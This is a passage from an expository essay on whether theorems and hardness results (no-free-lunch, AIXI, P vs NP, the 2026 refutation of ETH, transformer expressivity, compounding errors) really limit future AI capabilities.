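For example, suppose an unknown rule labels each of the eight strings of three binary digits 0 or 1, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of five strings and has to predict the other three. Eight rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the remaining strings. If all eight are equally likely, any set of predictions gets half the labels right on average. Even if all five labels matched the first digit of their strings, a learner that continued the pattern would do no better than one that predicted the opposite.

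The mathematics is correct, but the result is weak in practice because it assumes that all rules are equally likely. Almost all possible rules have no pattern. For strings of 400 digits, a typical rule is a random table of 2⁴⁰⁰ entries with no shorter description. The problems people care about come from a world with regularities, such as physical laws and grammar, and a learner that looks for simple patterns has a large advantage on them. Transformers, for example, have learned to handle text, computer code, images and protein sequences.

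The theorems show that no learner can beat chance without assumptions that suit its problems. But they limit average performance over problems that hardly ever occur, so it is a mistake to conclude from them that a general-purpose AI is impossible. Newcomb made a similar mistake about aeroplanes when he set a limit on the wrong quantity.

### AIXI as a ceiling

AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, assumes the opposite, that simple worlds are more likely. It takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It treats every environment a program could simulate as a hypothesis about the world. The starting weight of each hypothesis halves for every extra bit in its shortest program.

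Suppose one hypothesis needs a program of 100 bits and another needs 110. The first starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second. If the second predicts every observation with certainty and the first gives each a 50% chance, their weights are equal after 10 observations. After 20, the second has 1,024 times the weight of the first. AIXI updates all its hypotheses this way and then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It explores only when it expects the information to lead to more reward later.

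Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for the intelligence of any agent π:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, so it is an upper bound on intelligence in this sense. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may still beat it on a particular benchmark.

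No computer can run AIXI, because of the halting problem. Finding the shortest program that produces some data means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no procedure can always tell whether they will finish. Programmers can only approximate AIXI, and they get closer by testing more programs for longer. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* mentions an approximation that plays Pac-Man and other simple games. Brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in intelligence.

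AIXI is a much less useful ceiling than Carnot's theorem. An engineer can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency and compare a real engine with it, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or say how close an actual AI system comes to it. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. If translating between two languages takes a 100-bit program, the choice between them can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Genewein and colleagues say that theorists often consider this choice irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice.

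The theory gives them an upper bound on superintelligence, and also some reason to think that current methods could go a long way, since a model trained to predict huge amounts of text can be seen as a rough approximation of AIXI's predictor. They call this argument incomplete and inconclusive. They also concede that fundamental limits rarely settle what a superintelligence could do. The halting problem, for example, does not rule out simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate, because neither task requires a procedure that works for every program.

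### How the predictions have fared

Nobody has refuted these theorems, but applying them to future machines requires one assumption, that a program can simulate any physical process. Most scientists accept it, although Penrose has suggested that the brain depends on physics that no program can simulate. Turing's theorem would not apply to a machine that used such physics.

To show how hard it is to check even tiny programs, Alfonseca and colleagues pointed to idealised computers with five internal states and an unlimited tape. One of them, reported in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. In 2016 nobody had proved that it was the longest-running one that halts, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but might not. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. No single method can decide which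 machines halt for machines of every size, but people could still find a proof for each five-state machine.

Gödel's theorem also doesn't prevent computers from doing original mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the speed of quantum computers. Lucas's argument requires a machine's outputs to be the theorems of a consistent formal system. The systems that find such proofs also make mistakes, so their outputs don't meet this requirement. Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's limit only machines that never make mistakes. An AI system can guess, fail and try again, as mathematicians do, and have a separate program check the final proof.

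## Do hardness results limit future AI in practice?

No program can solve the halting problem, but programs can solve most of the problems that engineers and scientists care about if they have enough time. Hardness results concern how much time a program needs. If every possible program would need longer than the age of the universe to solve a problem, no AI that runs on a computer can solve it in practice. Theorists have believed for decades that many useful problems are this hard, but they have proved very little of it, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems refuted several of their best-known assumptions.

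### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, though most theorists expect they are not.

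The standard example is 3-SAT, which starts from a formula such as:

> (x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w) and (not y or not z or not w)

Each bracket is a clause, and each variable is true or false. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Here, setting x and z to true and y to false works. Checking a choice takes one pass through the formula, but finding one can take much longer, since n variables have 2ⁿ combinations. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no such program exists, so no AI can find one.

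Even so, a program can do much better than trying every combination. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes a 1985 method that takes about 1.62ⁿ steps. *On Computing k-CNF Formula Properties* credits Schöning with reducing this to about 1.333ⁿ in 1999. Schöning's program starts from random values, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its three variables at random. Any solution must differ from the current values on at least one of those three variables, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to it. If the program hasn't found a solution after a while, it starts again.

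For 100 variables, brute force needs 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰, while Schöning's method needs about 1.333ⁿ, or 3 × 10¹². At a billion steps a second, brute force would take about 40 trillion years and Schöning's method about an hour. For 400 variables, Schöning's method needs about 10⁵⁰ steps, which would take the gigawatt data centre about 10²⁰ years.

### Why real formulas are often easier

These figures describe worst-case hardness, meaning the difficulty of the hardest inputs of a given size. Chip designers routinely run SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables and get an answer, because their formulas are far easier than the worst case.

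Suppose an engineer wants to know whether two circuits with the same 20 inputs ever give different outputs. The formula that encodes this question has a variable for each of the circuits' 100,000 gates, so there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign values to its variables. But the 20 inputs determine every gate's output, so a program has to consider at most 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. Modern solvers exploit such dependencies without the engineer having to specify them. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and add a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

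Solvers still fail on some formulas. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest when they have about 4.3 clauses per variable. Nearly all formulas with far fewer clauses per variable have a solution, and nearly none with far more do, so a program can usually guess the answer from this ratio. Theorists cannot fully explain which practical formulas are easy.

A problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on almost every input, so a worst-case result is little help in predicting whether an AI could design a chip or plan a factory's schedule. Hardness matters more in cryptography, where people choose problems at random from a family they believe is hard in nearly every case. But P ≠ NP would not guarantee that such a family exists, because it concerns only the worst case.

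### Lower bounds that depend on an assumption

To prove that a problem is hard, a theorist has to rule out every program that could solve it quickly, including programs that nobody has thought of. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such proofs for general computers as far beyond current techniques, which is why theorists also study restricted machines. One recent attempt for general computers, a published proof of P ≠ NP, failed. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, object that it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms, much as Newcomb did about flying machines.

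Theorists usually settle for a conditional lower bound, a proof that a problem needs a certain running time if some unproved assumption is true. The proof uses a reduction, which translates one problem into another. For example, the Clique problem asks whether a network contains k points that are all joined to each other. To translate 3-SAT into Clique:

1. Draw a point for each of the three entries in every clause. A formula with 100 clauses gives 300 points.
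2. Join two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would.
3. Look for 100 points that are all joined. They pick one entry from each clause, and making all those entries true satisfies the formula.

A fast program for Clique would give a fast program for 3-SAT. So if no fast program exists for 3-SAT, none exists for Clique either.

The most widely used assumption of this kind was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999:

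> There is a constant c > 0 such that every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

This assumption is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if 3-SAT took 2^(√n) steps. Hundreds of conditional lower bounds depended on it.

The evidence for ETH was mostly that nobody had found a faster program. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch listed his reasons for believing several such assumptions in a note from about 2024, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Besides personal opinion, he had two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. The first was that many people had failed to find a fast program for SAT. The second, which he found more persuasive, was that such a program would also solve every other problem in NP. For ETH he had only the failed attempts, and he wished for a theorem like the one that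 links SAT to the rest of NP. Decades of failed attempts are some evidence, but they mostly show that the methods people tried do not work.

### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. The announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, called the company's manuscripts a form of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise their study. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to help examine the proof that their hypothesis was false. Anthropic soon released its own refutation. Both methods solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in this many steps:

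> 2^O(n log log n/√log n)

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) requires the exponent to be at least cn for some fixed c > 0. Here the exponent is n times log log n/√log n, up to a constant factor hidden by the O. Since log log n/√log n tends to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about formulas with longer clauses.

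Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the saving comes from. Anthropic's method turns the 3-SAT formula into a network of K tables, in which every two tables share a string of bits. The number of solutions is a sum over all settings of those bits. The method rewrites this sum as many simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of tables and repeats on the smaller network. Each extra level of merging squares the number of tables the method can handle and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which gives the square root in the running-time formula.

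People soon found shorter proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who came up with the main ideas themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them.

### When does the new method win?

The multiplier of n in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the multiplier would be 0.97 for a million variables, so the method would hardly improve on brute force. Schöning's running time of 1.333ⁿ equals 2^(0.415n), and the new multiplier would not fall below 0.415 until n reached about 2⁴⁵⁰.

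The real constants are worse. Majdoddin calculated when the bound for Anthropic's method first beats the best older programs, after improving the method in several ways:

| Task | Original method | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, with as many clauses as variables | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
| General 3-SAT | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables |

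Even the smallest of these figures, 2⁴²⁰, is about 3 × 10¹²⁶. Writing down one such formula would take more operations than the universe can have performed. The number of variables in the last row has about 2.6 billion digits. OpenAI's main method needs even more variables, because with fewer than about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) it tries every combination.

A better version might be faster on smaller problems, but Majdoddin also proved that no method in a class that includes Anthropic's and all of his own improvements can give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, in a model that counts only the main term of the running time. This is a narrow bounding argument about algorithms nobody has written. OpenAI's method already falls outside the class, although its constants are too large for it to do any better. A practical method would need a new idea, and the refutation of ETH gives some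 reason to take that possibility seriously.

### What survives

The new method speeds up a problem in NP only if a reduction can express it as 3-SAT without adding too many variables. Independent Set, which asks for a large group of points with no two joined, meets this condition. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems that apparently do not, mostly because the chosen points must form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness uses about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new exponent gives roughly n√log n × log log n, which is larger than n, so the method gives no speedup. It also does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. The best program for that problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

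An older and weaker assumption also survives. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which covers formulas with clauses of any length:

> For every ε > 0, no program solves SAT on formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that this is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L. Refuting it requires a program that reduces the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. At n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, that means dividing the exponent by about 1,000. The new method would divide the exponent by about three, even with a hidden constant of 1.

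Most of the old lower bounds can be rebuilt on SH with slightly smaller exponents. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size about s^b, SH rules out any program for that problem with an exponent of N^(1/b − ε), where N is the problem's size. Brunner and colleagues apply this rule to known reductions:

| Problem | Exponents that ETH ruled out | Exponents that SH rules out |
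|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | anything growing more slowly than n | n^(1−ε) |
| A tour through every point of a map whose roads never cross | anything growing more slowly than √n | n^(1/2−ε) |
| Placing the fewest guards to watch a hilly terrain | anything growing more slowly than n^(1/3) | n^(1/3−ε) |
| k × k Clique: one point from each of k rows, all joined | anything growing more slowly than k log k | k^(1−ε) |

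The last row shows a bound that the change weakens. SH cannot distinguish k from k log k, so the bound no longer shows that the obvious program for k × k Clique is close to the best possible. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers some of the sharper bounds from a different assumption, that no program can solve Clique in a time that grows as the same fixed power of the network's size for every k.

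A forecaster who relied on ETH to argue that some scheduling task would remain slow has lost very little in practice, because nobody could tell an exponent of n^0.99 from one of n at ordinary input sizes. But the case for SH is again mainly that nobody has found a program that violates it. Brunner and colleagues already list weaker assumptions to use if SH fails.

### Sorting out 3SUM and shortest paths

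Two other assumptions fell before ETH that month. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and a textbook program takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook program takes about n³ steps. Theorists had assumed that no program could reduce either exponent by any fixed amount. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with running times of n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it.

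Both results come from a faster way to multiply a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the answer are needed. Claude adapted a method from 1982 so that it skips the work for the other entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Their attempts came close to a method that worked, which suggests that failed attempts can be weak evidence that no such method exists.

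The saving is again tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n², and the running time doesn't halve until n reaches about 2¹²⁵⁰. These figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous.

The refutations spread quickly because theorists had linked dozens of problems by reductions, which they had used to argue that if 3SUM was hard, many other problems were hard too. But a reduction also lets a program for one problem solve another, so a single new algorithm sped up many of them at once. This is a serious weakness of conditional lower bounds, because a long list of seemingly hard problems can look like a lot of independent evidence when most of it depends on one assumption.

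For some problems, the argument for hardness no longer holds, but no one has found a faster program. For example, 3SUM reduces to the problem of finding three points on a straight line among n points in the plane, but no known reduction goes the other way. Nobody now knows whether a program can solve the three-point problem in substantially less than n² time.

Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be true. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) explains that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Gasarch writes on the Computational Complexity blog that one of his four favourite assumptions has been proved and three refuted. That record does not apply directly to P ≠ NP, because the refuted assumptions put precise exponents on particular problems. A small improvement was enough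 to refute them, whereas no improvement short of polynomial time would refute P ≠ NP.

### Factoring without new theory

In September 2026, factoring advanced much more in practice than in theory. The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

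The standard formula for the running time of the best known factoring method implies that an 896-bit number takes roughly 7 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number about 30 times as much as the 896-bit one. Weis warned that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit record. Better engineering alone is unlikely to close that gap, but a better algorithm could, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

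To predict what an AI can compute in the next few years, a forecaster needs to know how much computation a problem takes at the relevant size, which usually can't be determined from a result about very large inputs. The refutation of ETH overturned a central assumption but made no practical program faster. Some real keys became unsafe because of the RSA records, although these overturned no theorem or assumption.

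### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

One argument applies hardness directly to AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that no practical method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They make generous allowances. The engineer can use any learning method, the data contain no errors, and the finished program only has to choose humanlike behaviour noticeably more often than chance. The argument runs as follows:

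1. An engineer can draw samples of situations and of how people behave in them. The task is to find, in a reasonable time, a program of limited size that behaves suitably in new situations.
2. Suppose some method can always do this when such a program exists.
3. The same method could then tell apart two kinds of data: data that some short program predicts perfectly, and data that no short program predicts better than chance. One would run the method and test its program on fresh samples.
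4. Telling these apart is known to be as hard as any problem in NP, if one allows reductions that use random choices.
5. The method would therefore give fast randomised programs for every problem in NP. Assuming that no such programs exist, the method does not exist either.

A cipher shows why step 4 is plausible. Suppose a secret 128-bit key determines every label in a dataset. A short program containing the key predicts all the labels, but they look random to anyone without the key. A method that could learn any labels a short program can predict would therefore break the cipher.

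In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Step 3 requires the method to work on whatever data the hardness proof constructs, including data that look like the output of a cipher. But an engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method that works on human behaviour, even if it fails on all other data.

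This objection defeats the proof. If we replaced situations and behaviour with photographs and the labels "cat" and "dog", the same reasoning would show that no practical method can learn to recognise cats, which ordinary neural networks do well. The mistake resembles the misuse of the no-free-lunch theorems.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the argument. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove that human behaviour is hard to learn. The proof would also have to account for the learner's built-in preferences for some patterns over others, since these determine which data it can learn from. Children learn human behaviour, so it is learnable at least for a system with the right starting point, though defenders of the argument could fairly reply that nobody has proved it easy to learn.

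The theorem therefore depends on two unproved assumptions. The first is that some problems in NP have no fast randomised program. This is closely related to P ≠ NP, most theorists accept it, and the refutations of 2026 did not affect it. The second is that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest data the proof can construct, and there is little reason to believe that.

Even a repaired proof would limit only how well a machine can learn to imitate people, not what it can achieve. The AI systems that refuted ETH did not need to behave like people to find a proof that human theorists had missed for 27 years.

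## Do limits proved for one kind of network carry over to the next?

It is very difficult to prove that every possible program is slow at some task. Mathematicians can often prove much stronger limits for one kind of neural network, because the proof can use the details of its design. These theorems have generally been correct, but many forecasts based on them were wrong because developers changed the design.

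### Perceptrons

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify images. Minsky and Papert worked out what such a machine can compute in *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron calculates many simple features of an image, each independently of the others. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the features.

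Simple perceptrons cannot compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of black points in an image is odd. Suppose an image has two points, and the perceptron has one feature for each, with weights a and b and threshold θ.

1. If neither point is black, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so θ ≥ 0.
2. If only one point is black, the answer should be "yes", so a > θ and b > θ.
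3. If both are black, the answer should be "no", so a + b ≤ θ. But step 2 gives a + b > 2θ, which is at least θ, so no weights work.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one of its features depends on all n.

They found a similar problem with deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each feature depends only on points within a small region, and a long figure in two pieces is drawn so that a certain change at either end would join them, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. If the original total is 1 below the threshold and each change adds 3, either change alone brings the total to 2 above, and the perceptron correctly answers that the figure is connected. Both changes bring it to 5 above, so the perceptron gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Other weights fail too, because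 no feature covers both ends. Larger features would help, but on a grid of 100 by 100 points, some would each have to depend on many hundreds of points.

These proofs apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights and limited features. Adding a second layer easily solves the two-point problem. One unit detects whether at least one point is black, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first is on and the second is off. The difficulty in 1969 was training such a network. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) describes a later network that learned this task after 2,232 rounds of training.

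Papert complains that people read the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, when it had shown "something much less than this". By his account, more than half of it is about what perceptrons can do. But he admits that some hostility lay behind the work, and the misreading was not entirely the readers' fault. In a 1971 report, Minsky and Papert wrote that almost nothing was known about networks with an extra layer, yet they believed such networks could do little more than a simple perceptron. They had proved limits only for the simple perceptron, and their guess about networks with an extra layer was wrong.

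### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits can solve it with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, much like the final step of a perceptron.

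TC⁰ includes parity and the multiplication of whole numbers. It probably excludes many tasks with a long series of dependent steps, such as tracking five cups while someone keeps swapping them. It probably also excludes deciding whether a route joins two points in a network, a relative of Minsky and Papert's connectedness problem. Like most hardness results, these exclusions depend on unproved assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

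Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. In the cups example, a network could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A million swaps would take 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. A transformer with 100 layers might have enough layers for a million swaps, although training it to use them that way could be difficult.

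Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Developers need parallel designs to train huge models efficiently, so such limits could have been a weakness of the whole approach.

### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal noted in the paper that the theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Language models already did this whenever they wrote more than one token. A model that writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering can use each token to record its progress.

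Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of n tokens:

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a program can solve with very little (logarithmic) memory |
| About n | At least every task that a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, such as tracking the cups |
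| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer. In the proof, it imitates a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction moved. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the transformer can add up the past moves to find the current position, then look up the last symbol written there. With no limit on the number of steps, it can imitate any program.

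Extra computation matters most when later steps can use the results of earlier ones. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a result in which blank tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel but leave it inside TC⁰. Running the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs, can take it beyond TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) finds that written steps also make transformers more powerful when the transformers' numbers have a fixed precision, as in real models.

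Parallelism still has a drawback, which is now the time that reasoning takes. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning take nearly three hours, and extra chips do little to shorten this because each step depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps was probably impractical. Their warning holds for very long calculations, but developers now sell models that reason for many thousands of tokens.

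### Do small errors add up to failure?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argued that longer answers create a different problem. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

> P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide in which LeCun assumed that errors are independent and called their accumulation "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Under that assumption, if each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000, at 10,000 tokens.

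The algebra is correct, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind it, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The second assumption matters more, because a system that can find and correct its errors can succeed even if those errors are independent.

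Suppose the model writes its 10,000 tokens as 100 blocks of 100. Each block is correct with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. If a program tests every block and the model rewrites any that fail, the whole answer is eventually correct. The model writes about 11,050 tokens on average, only a tenth more than before, though the tests take some computation too. If the tests miss 1% of the bad blocks, the whole answer is still correct about 90% of the time. Shannon's theorem about noisy channels likewise shows that a long message can arrive intact even though noise corrupts some of its symbols.

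This solution requires a good test. Programmers can run code and mathematicians can use proof checkers, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a business plan. The argument about compounding errors is therefore more plausible for work that is hard to check.

Many errors also do no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only some tokens are critical. If 100 of the 10,000 tokens are critical, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and the others hardly ever cause a failure, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. This is a model of how errors might behave, and the number of critical tokens surely varies between tasks.

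### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar exponential pattern in data on software and research tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, then for a task of length t:

> P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

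An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people less than two minutes.

The formula has the same form as LeCun's, but Ord fitted it to the performance of whole agents, including any mistakes they corrected. The 50% time horizon, h, can also change and has been doubling every few months, so the formula describes how one agent's success falls with task length and places no limit on later agents.

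Ord has since revised the model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton suggests that the failure rate falls during a task. Raising t/h to a power K below 1 allows for this. The table illustrates this with K = 0.6 and the same two-hour horizon.

| Time a person needs | Success at a constant failure rate | Success at a falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
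| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from errors, but it does not prove this. If some tasks suit an agent and others do not, most failures on the unsuitable tasks come early, so the average failure rate falls even if the agent never corrects an error.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

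*Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could combine many simple steps, using multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. Each task has a known procedure, so the researchers could graph its steps and see how accuracy changed as the graph grew. When asked for the answer directly, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on many worked examples, and it did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

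Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers often match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. They also proved a version of the compounding-error argument for repeated steps. Their experiments are good evidence about the models of 2023, but their explanation is less certain. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem about single-pass transformers does not rule it out. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by comparison, to multiply with written steps, then gradually removed the steps. The model could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any out. The architecture could do the task, but ordinary training had not produced the right procedure.

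*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) describes errors that compounding does not fully explain. Models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when the earlier digits of the answer were correct than when they were wrong, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and should be easy to compute. The errors are therefore not independent, and in this case an early error makes a later one more likely.

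In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer another explanation for failures on long, repetitive tasks: small errors in the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens, build up until they change an output. Their formula predicts accuracy from only two numbers, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. Its predictions closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions, and changing the prompt reduced the errors. If they are right, models can fail on long problems even when they follow the correct procedure.

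### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (June 2025), tested models trained to reason at length on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, with a program checking every move. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium versions, and both failed completely on hard ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models started to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the procedure for one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, hardly helped.

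In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and their accuracy fell to zero at about ten disks, which take 1,023 moves.

In a reply that began partly as a joke, Alex Lawsen objected that the full list of moves would not fit within the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete list for 12 disks but not for 13, which need 8,191 moves. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles but cannot explain the failures at ten disks, where the list takes only about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, so scoring a model as wrong on them shows nothing about its ability to reason.

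Compounding errors may explain some of the remaining failures. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without an error only 36% of the time. Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote one. This shows that they could produce the method, though not that they could carry it out move by move.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They gave a language model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had come up sufficiently more often than any other. With an error rate of 0.1% per move and no correction, the chance of success would have been about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The result shows that an unreliable component can be part of a very reliable system, which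 the compounding-error argument had seemed to rule out. It is not evidence that the model can plan, because people designed the strategy and divided up the work.

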